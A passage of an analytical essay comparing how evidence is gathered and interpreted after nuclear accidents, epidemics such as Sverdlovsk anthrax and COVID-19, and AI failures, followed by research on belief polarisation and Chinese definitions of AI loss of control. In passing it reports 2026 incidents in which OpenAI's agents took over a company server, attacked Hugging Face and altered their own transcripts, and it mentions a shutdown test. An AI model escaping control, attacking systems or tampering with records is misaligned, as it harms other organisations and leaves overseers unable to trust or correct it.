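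One member said that the panel started at odds of four to one in favour of an explosion and finished at four to one against. By Bayes' rule, this implies that the panel treated what it learned as about sixteen times more probable if no bomb had gone off than if one had. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on how thoroughly anyone had searched for fallout. Finding none is strong evidence against a bomb if a search would almost certainly have found some. But the air force took several days to send aircraft, and they had a large area of ocean to search. John Deutch, then a senior energy official, called the delay "chillingly bad", although he still thinks there was no test.

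Later work has moved the evidence back towards a bomb. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, Wright and De Geer found a similar disagreement between the sensors in the record of a 1974 French test, though it began later in the flash. They also argue that most debris from a meteoroid would have flown out of the sensors' view. In a companion paper of the same title (De Geer and Wright, 2018), they add traces of iodine-131 in the thyroids of Australian sheep, which may have grazed under the fallout, and underwater sounds consistent with an explosion. The US Navy's laboratory analysed the sounds in a 300-page report in 1980, but the government kept it secret, and Garwin thinks nobody can judge that evidence properly without the details.

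Politics makes the panel's verdict harder to assess. Proof of an Israeli or South African test would have forced an awkward decision on Carter's government, and a defence intelligence official called the panel's report a "white-wash". Panel members find that accusation insulting, and Garwin insists that they would have resigned rather than slant their findings. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* describes a 2019 reunion of participants at which John Despres, who worked on the case at the CIA, offered a subtler explanation. He thought the standard of proof for taking action was too high for the available intelligence to meet, and that this was convenient for everyone, "and therefore there was no need for pressure."

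At the same meeting, the physicist Richard Muller, another panel member, put the likelihood of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets". Carter had come to believe the opposite. In February 1980 he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. Forty years later, some of the best-informed people still disagreed about what kind of event it had been.

### The ruthenium cloud

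In the 2017 dispute over a radioactive cloud, the measurements were excellent and both sides accepted them. On 2 October a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106 in the air. Within days 27 other European countries had detected it too, at up to about 0.15 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per cubic metre. These levels were harmless, but they were the highest levels of ruthenium-106 reported in Europe since Chernobyl.

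Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) explains how scientists traced the source. Ruthenium-106 comes from nuclear fission, but a damaged reactor would have released many other substances with it, and monitoring stations found none. Medical devices contain too little of it to contaminate a continent. The remaining explanation was an accident at a plant that processes used reactor fuel. Models of the winds pointed to the Volga and southern Urals, where Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion, still reprocesses fuel.

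Some filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which made it possible to estimate how long the fuel had been out of its reactor. Ruthenium-103 loses half its activity every 39.2 days and ruthenium-106 every 371.8 days. If $R_0$ is the ratio of the first to the second when the fuel leaves the reactor, then after $t$ days the ratio is

$$R(t) = R_0 \times 2^{-t\left(\frac{1}{39.2} - \frac{1}{371.8}\right)}$$

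The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 in spent fuel halves about every 44 days. After a year and a half, it has fallen by a factor of nearly 6,000, but sensitive instruments can still detect the ruthenium-103. After four years, a more usual wait before reprocessing, it has fallen by a factor of about ten billion, and the ruthenium-103 would have been undetectable. Because instruments did detect it, the scientists concluded that someone had processed the fuel only one and a half to two years after it left the reactor.

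Processing such recently used fuel would be dangerous, but there was a plausible reason to do it. Mayak had agreed to make an intensely radioactive cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, and recently used fuel was the practical way to make it strong enough. The organisers cancelled the experiment a few months after the release because Mayak could not deliver the source. The estimate of the fuel's age depended on how the reactor had used it, so Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured the stable isotopes of ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna. The mixture matched fully used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, not fuel used to produce plutonium for weapons.

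Rosatom, the Russian state company that owns Mayak, denied any incident at its sites. Russian officials and commentators suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite or a source in Romania instead. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) excluded both, using about 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of fallout on the ground. International officials also confirmed that no satellite with a suitable power source had come down at the time.

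The evidence from around Mayak is weaker. Russia's weather service found ruthenium at nearly 1,000 times the normal level in a neighbouring village, according to the environmental group Bellona (2017). But the deputy head of a Russian nuclear safety institute argued that levels near the source would have been hundreds of thousands of times above normal. A French group that tested eight soil samples from near the plant found significant ruthenium in only one, though that sample came from the direction the cloud had probably taken. The 1957 accident may have made the new one harder to investigate. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, reports that Mayak commissioned a clean-up around a reprocessing building in December 2017, supposedly to remove contamination from 1957.

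The Russian Academy of Sciences invited foreign experts to join an inquiry, which met twice in 2018. A French participant said that all the foreign members agreed the source was probably in the Mayak region, but the Russian members disagreed. He did not expect a final report. The inquiry's Russian chairman, Leonid Bolshov, accepts Masson and colleagues' data but rejects their conclusion. He points to low contamination in the soil around Mayak and thinks a satellite could still have been the source.

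The European case is much stronger, since Bolshov's alternative requires a satellite that nobody has identified. But Russia could reject the European case with few consequences. The French participant thought the release would rank at level 4 or 5 on the international scale of nuclear accidents, where Chernobyl is a 7. The IAEA assigns a rating only after a country reports an event on its territory, and when the agency asked 43 countries in the region, none reported one.

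## Is the evidence of an epidemic clearer than that of an AI failure?

Travellers carry a virus across borders, so a government can rarely hide a large epidemic for long. Outsiders can count the sick and the dead, and take samples from patients in their own hospitals. From a sample they can read the virus's genome, its full set of genetic instructions, and compare it with those of related viruses. Like the mix of isotopes in nuclear fallout, a genome is physical evidence that they can check for themselves.

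All of this is good evidence that an epidemic exists, but much weaker evidence of where it began. Every new patient adds to the proof that a disease is spreading, while clues to its source come only from the first few infections, which usually happen before anyone is looking for the disease. COVID-19 is the extreme case. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) counts more than 7 million reported deaths and puts the true toll at 20 million or more, yet scientists and governments still disagree about how the virus first infected people.

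### Bad meat or a leak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People can catch it by touching an infected animal, eating its meat or, rarely, inhaling the bacterium's spores. After news of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980, Soviet journals blamed meat from sick livestock, and officials kept to that account for years. American agencies suspected that spores had leaked from a military microbiology facility in the city, which raised the question of whether the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

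The Soviet account fit some of the facts. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city fell ill that spring. In 1988, two Soviet physicians presented the account in the United States. They described 79 gut infections, which killed 64 people, and 17 skin infections, which killed nobody. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard them and found the story plausible, but wanted more evidence. They could not study the outbreak on site until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

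By then the hospital records were gone. Local officials said the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated them. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) instead used a list of 68 dead that came from KGB files and that the Russian government was using to compensate families. They also interviewed relatives and survivors, read gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, and collected notes that pathologists had kept. The death toll is still disputed. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that claimed as many as a thousand.

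The pathologists had also kept tissue. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reported that the autopsies consistently showed bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes of the chest, a sign of inhaled anthrax. Only nine of the 42 bodies had inflamed lymph nodes around the intestines, where anthrax from meat would be expected to cause damage. This was strong evidence that the victims had breathed in the spores, but it did not show where the spores came from.

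### Why the map was so convincing

To find the source, Meselson and colleagues worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April, which was at work for most and at home for pensioners, night workers and people on holiday. Of the 66, 57 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

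The date came from five reservists who lived and worked outside the area but had attended classes at an army base inside the strip. One man's diary confirmed that the classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, for most of the day. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages further south along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

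Tainted meat gives no reason for the cases to follow the wind, because meat travels by road to shops and kitchens, though it could explain the sick sheep and, if it was sold there, a cluster of patients in one district. The timing is also a problem. The Soviet account required animals to fall ill first, in late March, but the earliest animal deaths with a documented anthrax diagnosis were on 5 April, a day after the first human case.

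The wind data give a rough likelihood ratio. If spores escaped from the facility, the victims were almost certain to lie along that day's wind. If meat caused the outbreak, the match was a coincidence, and winds from that direction made up fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of April. The match is therefore about fifty times more probable if spores escaped, which would raise a 10% estimate of a leak's probability to about 85%. The true ratio is lower because the investigators had about two days of wind to choose from, but the autopsies are separate evidence and raise the probability again.

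One objection was that a leak should have struck hardest right beside the facility. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud thins as it travels but also widens, so it reaches more people. They calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres, the dose along the middle of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, while the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four. They had no explanation for why nobody under 24 seems to have caught inhaled anthrax. The meat account has the same problem, since children also eat meat.

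The map located the source but did not show what had gone wrong there. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no escape. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979 and later became Russia's president, said in 1992 that the KGB had admitted a military cause. He gave no details, and the chairman of a disarmament committee he had created then expressed doubt. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His account is believable, but it is one man's, and Frontline reported that Western inspectors had never been allowed in to check.

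The genome did not help much to identify the source either. Scientists later sequenced the bacterium from the preserved tissue of two victims, and Miller, in *anthrax mystery*, quotes their leader calling it "an ordinary strain", similar to those the Soviet Union and China had used for vaccines. Obvious engineering would have pointed to a weapons programme, but an ordinary strain could have come from a weapons plant, a vaccine laboratory or an infected sheep.

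### The influenza of 1977

In another outbreak, the genome was the best clue. H1N1 influenza had disappeared from people in 1957. In December 1977 the Soviet Union told WHO that it was back, and it became known as Russian flu. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, scientists in China had already isolated the same virus in May or June. WHO's network had more than 60 national influenza laboratories at the time (*65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network*), so even a good detection system can miss the first months of an outbreak.

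The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it passes from person to person, so two decades of hidden circulation should have produced many differences. As far as anyone knows, it also doesn't lie dormant in the body. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* therefore raises the possibility that the virus had been kept in a deep freeze, which would mean that somebody had been experimenting with it. Almost all the patients were under 25, which is consistent with the virus's age, because older people had already been exposed to H1N1.

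Storage in a freezer explains the virus much better than any natural process, but it leaves open who thawed the virus and what they were doing. It may have escaped in a laboratory accident, or it may have come from a trial of a live vaccine, in which researchers deliberately give people a weakened virus. In April 1976, experts at a WHO meeting had urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* explains that they were responding to reports that several researchers outside Western Europe planned to make such vaccines. The virus's genome fits both explanations, but a laboratory accident would call for better containment, while a vaccine trial would call for a ban on certain experiments.

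### COVID-19

A WHO advisory group of 27 scientists spent more than three years studying the origin of COVID-19 and reported in June 2025. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus, and nothing new to support China's suggestion that the virus arrived on imported frozen food. The two explanations it took seriously were infection from an animal and a research-related accident. Most of the published evidence supports the first. But the closest known relatives of the virus, from bats in China and Laos, are too different to be its direct source, and nobody has found the animal that passed it to people. The group could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident because it had not received the records it needed.

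Virologists are more confident about the origin of COVID-19. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies that found the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wildlife. Michael Worobey, who worked on the studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a laboratory leak would have produced this pattern by coincidence.

This map is less decisive than the one from Sverdlovsk, because COVID-19 spreads between people and anthrax does not. Each anthrax victim had been where the spores were, but a cluster of COVID-19 cases only shows where the virus spread well, which could be where it first infected people or a crowded place that an infected person visited. Worobey's figure depends on the assumption that the second possibility is very unlikely. A 2024 study adds a little support for the first, since it found genetic traces of the virus and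 of susceptible animals in the same part of the market. The WHO group accepts that the market mattered in the early spread, but not that the pandemic certainly began there.

China could settle some of this by releasing records it has withheld. When it announced the report, WHO (2025) said that China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. This secrecy, which people often treat as a sign of a leak, is weak evidence for one, because China has withheld records that might implicate the market as well as the laboratories.

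Three members of the group, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked for their names to be left off the report, and a fourth resigned. The other 23 restated their position in *COVID's origins* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal Nature in February 2026. They still favoured an animal source and said there could be no certainty without more data. Their term has ended, and WHO has called for new members for a second term.

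American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know, a non-profit newsroom, sued for a January 2025 memo and obtained it in June 2026. Its article *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory event. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural origin, and the memo described both as plausible. The CIA had changed its position with low confidence and, according to AllSides' *New CIA assessment claims COVID-19 virus 'probably' came from Chinese laboratory* (2025), without any new intelligence.

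The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page whose full title includes "The True Origins of Covid-19", expresses none of this uncertainty. The US government has not been fully open either. The WHO group asked the United States, Germany and China for information, and had not received everything it needed by the time it reported. In November 2026, Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* described a retired intelligence officer's dispute with the government over records it was still withholding.

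### Reactors, viruses and agents side by side

The table sets these outbreaks beside the nuclear accidents and the AI incidents of 2026.

| | Reactor accident | Epidemic | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Usually, if fallout crosses a border | Yes, once it spreads widely | Only if it reaches their systems or somebody discloses it |
| Is there an agreed measurement? | Yes: radioactivity and isotope ratios | Yes: cases, deaths and genomes, though counts can be far too low | No: incident counts depend on the definition |
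| Can the source be traced? | Often, to a region or a plant | Sometimes: to one compound in Sverdlovsk, but not for COVID-19 | Often, but usually with the developer's help |
| Can the cause be established? | Rarely without the operator's records | Rarely without laboratory records | Partly, from transcripts and reruns |
| Who holds the records? | The operator and its government; foreign stations hold their own samples | Hospitals, laboratories and governments; families and foreign laboratories hold some evidence | The developer; a victim holds its own logs |
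| Can the record be altered? | Paperwork can, but fallout over several countries cannot | Files can disappear, but tissue and graves may remain | Yes, by people and by the agents themselves |
| Can the event be reproduced? | Only in calculations and simulations | Only in part, with animals or stored samples | Often, if the model and the test environment still exist |

Physical disasters leave clearer evidence of whether something happened and how large it was. Sweden could test its own air for fallout from Chernobyl without anyone's permission, and any country can sequence a virus from its own patients. AI failures release nothing comparable from a data centre for outsiders to test. The public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over one of the company's own servers only because OpenAI disclosed it, and Hugging Face detected the July attack because it was the target.

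Some of the difference, though, comes from the size of the events being compared. People who say that a meltdown or a plague would be unmistakable are usually thinking of Chernobyl or COVID-19, and comparing them with break-ins that killed nobody. If an AI failure shut down the ambulance services of a dozen cities, anyone could count the dead. People would then argue about the cause, which has not been at all clear in the physical cases. Experts took six years to revise their explanation of Chernobyl, and nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm what happened in the Sverdlovsk facility.

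AI investigators have some advantages over epidemic investigators in establishing causes. Meselson and colleagues had to ask bereaved families where their relatives had been on a Monday thirteen years earlier. METR could read what the agents wrote during the attack, although the agents had altered some of the transcripts. A bigger advantage is being able to rerun events. Google DeepMind could repeat its shutdown test as often as it liked, but Meselson and colleagues could not repeat the release of the spores. They could only estimate that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, because they had to infer the lethal dose from experiments on monkeys, which gave very different answers.

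Only those who hold the logs and the model have these advantages, as METR found when OpenAI closed off access to its research model. In Sverdlovsk, the KGB confiscated the hospital files, but the gravestones, the relatives' memories and the pathologists' tissue samples remained, and the wind records that dated the leak were in an archive in Colorado. An AI failure that stays inside one company may leave no such evidence outside it. A Chinese investigator who distrusted an American company's account, or an American who distrusted a Chinese company's, would then have no independent evidence to check it against.

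## Do accidents bring people who disagree about a technology closer together?

A Chinese and an American investigator who read the same reliable account of an AI failure might disagree more afterwards than before. In three studies, Plous (1991, *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*) gave supporters and opponents of a technology identical accounts of breakdowns. Supporters focused on the safeguards having worked, while opponents focused on the breakdown having happened. In one experiment, after reading about a real nuclear power failure that ended safely, supporters were more certain that nuclear power is safe and opponents were more certain that it is unsafe.

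Both groups could have had their facts right. A breakdown that ends safely is evidence about how often faults occur and about what happens when they do. Someone who always expected faults learns little from the fact that one occurred and a good deal from how it ended, while someone who had believed the engineers' promises that faults would not occur learns mostly from the fact that one did.

People could divide over the Hugging Face attack in the same way. Optimists can point out that Hugging Face caught the agents and locked them out, while pessimists can point out that the agents attacked at all. But optimists have less evidence for their view here than Plous's readers had, because the safeguards that worked were Hugging Face's, and OpenAI's did not stop the attack.

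### Near misses

Research suggests that how people interpret a near miss affects their later decisions. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. They studied decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise.

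When a tree happens to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can feel either safe or lucky. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Dillon thinks near misses affect people mainly through how bad they imagine the outcome to be, and less through how likely they think it is. If that is also true of AI, two officials could agree on the exact chance of another escape and still disagree about whether it matters, because one pictures a week of repairs and the other pictures a hospital without computers.

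One agent in the July attack could have deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided against it. An official inclined to the first reading would conclude that the model had some restraint, while one inclined to the second would notice that the machines survived only because of the model's decision.

Near misses don't always make people complacent, though. Dillon describes a study of South Carolina, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 but the storm struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation had only a minor effect on whether they decided to evacuate again.

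### How agreement about the evidence can widen a gap

Two people can also end up further apart without any bias, even when they agree about what an incident shows. A sceptic might give a probability of 5% to the earlier claim that AI agents will resist reliable control as they grow more capable, while a worried observer gives it 50%. If an agent then breaks into another company, both might agree that such an event is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3).

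The sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 19, or 5%, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19, or about 14%. The worried observer starts at 1 to 1, or 50%, and ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. Both have raised their odds by the same factor, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 45 percentage points to about 61.

In odds, the gap has not changed. The worried observer's odds were 19 times the sceptic's before the incident and are 19 times the sceptic's after it. The same is true in log-odds, where the distance between them is

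$$\ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$$

both before and after, because the incident adds $\ln 3$ to each side. A pollster who asked these two people for percentages might report that the incident had polarised them, although they agreed completely about its significance.

Now suppose the sceptic thinks that AI companies stage their warnings, and that a company whose agents were really getting out of control would keep quiet. To this sceptic, a public alarm suggests that there is nothing serious to hide. The sceptic judges the event half as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a ratio of one half, so the 5% falls to about 2.6%. The table shows how each observer's probability changes if more such incidents follow.

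| Incidents so far | Worried observer, ratio 3 | Sceptic, ratio 3 | Sceptic who suspects staging, ratio ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 75% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 90% | 32% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 99% | 81% | 0.3% |

The first sceptic eventually catches up, but the gap is smaller than it was at the start only after three incidents. If both observers would support a costly pause in AI development only when they put the risk above 30%, the first incident changes neither one's decision, and the second persuades this sceptic to support a pause. The sceptic who suspects staging never supports one, and each new incident widens the disagreement. More warnings would help persuade the first sceptic, but somebody would have to show the other that the warnings were genuine before more of them could help. Hugging Face's own disclosure of the July attack is unusually good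 evidence that they are.

The table also assumes that each incident is independent evidence, but four break-ins through the same badly designed server would provide little more evidence than one.

### When moving apart is reasonable

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can follow ordinary probability theory and still draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, though psychologists had long treated such disagreement as irrational. Its example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is better. Both inferences are reasonable given what each believed about who was playing white.

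Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence when they disagree about some other fact that affects what the evidence means. In the chess game, that fact is who has the white pieces, and in the invented AI example, it is whether companies stage warnings. If two people differ only in their prior for the disputed claim, and agree on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, they must update in the same direction.

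Jern and colleagues suggest that Plous's readers may have differed in how they viewed machines in general. Some may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe plant contains them, so a contained breakdown is what they would expect from a safe plant. Others may have thought that a safe plant has no breakdowns, so any breakdown points to an unsafe one. This explanation is plausible, but Jern and colleagues don't claim to know that the readers thought this way. They also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities. Depending on the set-up, between about 5% and 12% of these produced this kind of divergence, which makes it uncommon but not extremely rare.

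Probability theory can justify only some of this polarisation. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real beliefs often change in ways people could have predicted, which the standard theory forbids. Under that theory, someone who knows they will be more worried about AI in a year, whatever happens, should already be that worried. A campaigner who would be alarmed by an escape, and equally alarmed by a year without one because the agents must be hiding something, is no longer learning from events. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but the argument requires giving up some of the standard theory's assumptions.

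### Do people really move apart?

The belief that evidence polarises people comes largely from an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study and its researchers' replies.

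*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the results. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. This habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's existing view is called biased assimilation. After reading everything, supporters reported moving 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points away from it.

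After seeing only a study's result, both groups reported shifting their views toward it. They diverged after reading the study's details and criticisms of it. If AI incidents work the same way, a headline about a break-in could briefly bring people closer together, and the technical reports that follow could give each side reasons to return to its old position. This is speculative, because the pattern was less clear when Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment.

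Jern and colleagues show that even this split could be reasonable. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks that most experts disagree and that their studies are unreliable when most experts are wrong. The supporter then has a reason to discount a study that finds no deterrent effect. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, reading one study on each side raises the supporter's belief from 80% to about 88%. An opponent with mirror-image beliefs falls from 20% to about 12%. Many people in the AI debate reason in a similar way. Some think companies exaggerate the danger and others think companies conceal it, so each side has a reason to discount part of a company's report.

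But the students' views may not have moved apart, because the experiment relied on their own reports of how much their views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and also found polarisation in the changes people reported, generally stronger among those with extreme views. According to Guess and Coppock, however, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after has found it. People apparently report that their views have strengthened when their views haven't changed.

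The 1979 experiment also had no control group. All the students read both studies, so nobody could tell what either study did on its own. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly giving people different amounts of evidence. Among the 118 who read one study on each side, as in 1979, they closely reproduced the original results, including the reported polarisation. But when they compared people who had received different evidence, they found that each study denying that the death penalty deters crime lowered belief in deterrence, on a seven-point scale, by about 0.5 among conservatives and 0.2 among liberals. Each study supporting deterrence raised it by about 0.3 among liberals and 0.1 among conservatives, though the last figure is too small to distinguish from chance.

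So each group's views shifted most in response to the evidence it presumably liked least, perhaps because they could shift further in that direction. Opinions about the death penalty itself changed less than beliefs about deterrence. After an AI incident, a sceptic could likewise decide that agents are harder to control than they had thought and still not support a new law.

A second experiment, on the minimum wage, gives the clearest example of parallel updating, in which opposed groups change their views in the same direction. Videos arguing for a higher minimum wage raised the hourly amount that Democrats favoured by about $1.50 and the amount that Republicans favoured by about $0.80. Videos arguing against it lowered those amounts by about $1.40 and $1.05 respectively. People who started with extreme views also moved with the evidence. A third experiment, on gun control, found mostly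 small effects and one hint of a backlash, among people who cared little about the issue, but the backlash disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons.

Biased assimilation is therefore real, but someone can call a study poor and still end up slightly closer to its conclusion. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also found that genuine polarisation occurs, but infrequently. They distinguish it from a similar-looking shift, in which a person with no particular opinion reads the evidence and forms a moderate one. Such a shift is probably common after AI incidents, since many people had never thought about whether an agent might break into a company.

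It is less certain how far these results apply to accidents. Guess and Coppock's materials each argued for one side, whereas a breakdown that ends safely can support either. People may well change their views in the same direction when the evidence clearly supports one side, but divide, as Plous's readers did, when they first have to decide which side it supports. Most AI incidents so far have been ambiguous in this way. A good test would randomly assign people to read either an account of the July attack or an unrelated article of the same length, then compare how supporters and opponents of AI responded.

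### What opinion polls can add

Outside the laboratory, the best-known example is the accident at Three Mile Island. In March 1979 a reactor at this plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, without causing any immediate deaths. The forum essay *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* summarises the polls. Beforehand, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45%. The share with no opinion fell from over 20% to under 10%. (The earlier figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't all come from the same poll.)

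Support for new plants fell by 15 points, a net loss of about a quarter of supporters. It would have held steady if every supporter had reacted like those Plous studied, so the drop fits parallel updating better. But Three Mile Island was much more frightening than an account of safeguards that worked. The company's spokespeople repeatedly had to take back reassurances they had given the public. One said there was no risk of a meltdown, and soon afterwards the regulator announced that one was possible.

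Support for nuclear power had also been slipping before the Three Mile Island accident, so part of the later fall might have happened anyway. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of polls in the magazine *Resources*, cites Harris surveys in which supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one some years earlier but by only two to one in October 1978. Support also recovered for a while a few months after the accident, then dropped again, partly because an official report brought a second wave of news. Depending on the month, a single poll could have made the change in opinion look lasting or temporary.

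Comparisons of AI polls from before and after July 2026 share two problems. The facts of the July attack came out in stages, so people surveyed in early August were reacting to a different story from those surveyed in September. A question about whether AI worries people also picks up fears about jobs, schools and fake videos, so a rise in reported worry may have nothing to do with agents.

Even a perfectly timed poll with identical wording could miss polarisation if it reported only the average. Suppose 100 people rate their worry about losing control of AI from 0 to 10. Sixty start at 7 and forty at 3, for an average of 5.4. If everyone becomes half a point more worried, the average rises to 5.9 and the gap between the two groups stays at 4 points. The average also rises to 5.9 if the sixty climb to 8.5 and the forty fall to 2, but the gap widens to 6.5 points.

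To tell these cases apart, a pollster has to question the same people twice, or at least sort the answers by something the incident cannot have changed, such as age. Sorting by how people feel about AI after the attack does not work, because the attack may have moved some of them between groups. A pollster should ask for probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. The sceptic who goes from 5% to 14% still answers "no" when asked whether AI is likely to escape human control, so the poll records no change.

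Commentators' reactions can't replace such a survey. A few, such as Gary Marcus, reacted in ways their earlier views would not have suggested, while other critics interpreted the attack to fit what they already believed. People who write about AI for a living have public positions to defend, so they may be slower than everyone else to change their minds. They are also more likely to get attention when they do.

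### When alarm turns into action

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* also argues that publicity and public distrust explain why that accident led to political action when earlier ones had not, and that its size mattered little. Some earlier American accidents had killed people but attracted much less notice. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear company that covers up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before Three Mile Island, and the accident took up 40% of evening television news in the first week of the crisis. Many people already distrusted the industry, and the contradictory statements deepened that distrust.

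People also didn't need to understand the accident to be alarmed by it. In one newspaper's poll, 36% of people thought it would produce a mushroom cloud. This should reassure anyone who worries that AI is too technical to alarm the public, but it also suggests that alarm may not follow the evidence. If people react for reasons unconnected with the danger, they will sometimes react strongly to incidents that are poor evidence of it.

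The government's response did not necessarily make reactors safer either. President Carter set up a commission, and the government reorganised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the regulator's internal reports suggest that it often failed to inspect plants and didn't know enough to see what needed changing. According to the essay, the industry's informal self-regulation did more for safety because its engineers understood the machines. Reactor building slowed in the 1980s in large part because of economic trends and rules that predated the accident.

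The essay is based on about 50 hours' work on a single case, and it describes its evidence as relatively weak. It also points out that American politics has become more partisan since 1979 and that the AI industry may have more influence than the nuclear industry had. The July attack showed another difference between the two technologies. The obvious defence against AI hackers is more AI, as Nvidia's alliance for open models argued, whereas building another reactor does nothing to stop a meltdown. So even if people all become more afraid of AI agents, they may still disagree about whether to build fewer of them.

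Countries can also react very differently to the same accident. After Chernobyl, the strength of public feeling in European countries did not match how badly the fallout had affected them. French opinion about nuclear power was similar to opinion in Germany and Finland, but only the German and Finnish anti-nuclear movements largely succeeded in halting new plants. They had found powerful allies, including the new Green Party in Germany. The French movement had no political party behind it, and France went on building reactors.

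## How does the Chinese state interpret AI failures?

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), can describe both a skidding car and a machine takeover. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. The entry, written by a scholar of military law, distinguishes between a system that stops behaving according to set rules or human wishes and one that people can no longer operate and manage.

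Under Tsinghua CISS's proposed definition, control has failed if either an AI system does not pursue the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition covers any agent that leaves its sandbox, and many ordinary bugs. The second condition is closer to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, but it doesn't require recovery to be difficult. By CISS's definition, OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in July 2026.

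Chinese guidance also applies 失控 ("loss of control") to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from a model how to make them. Western researchers would call this risk misuse rather than loss of control.

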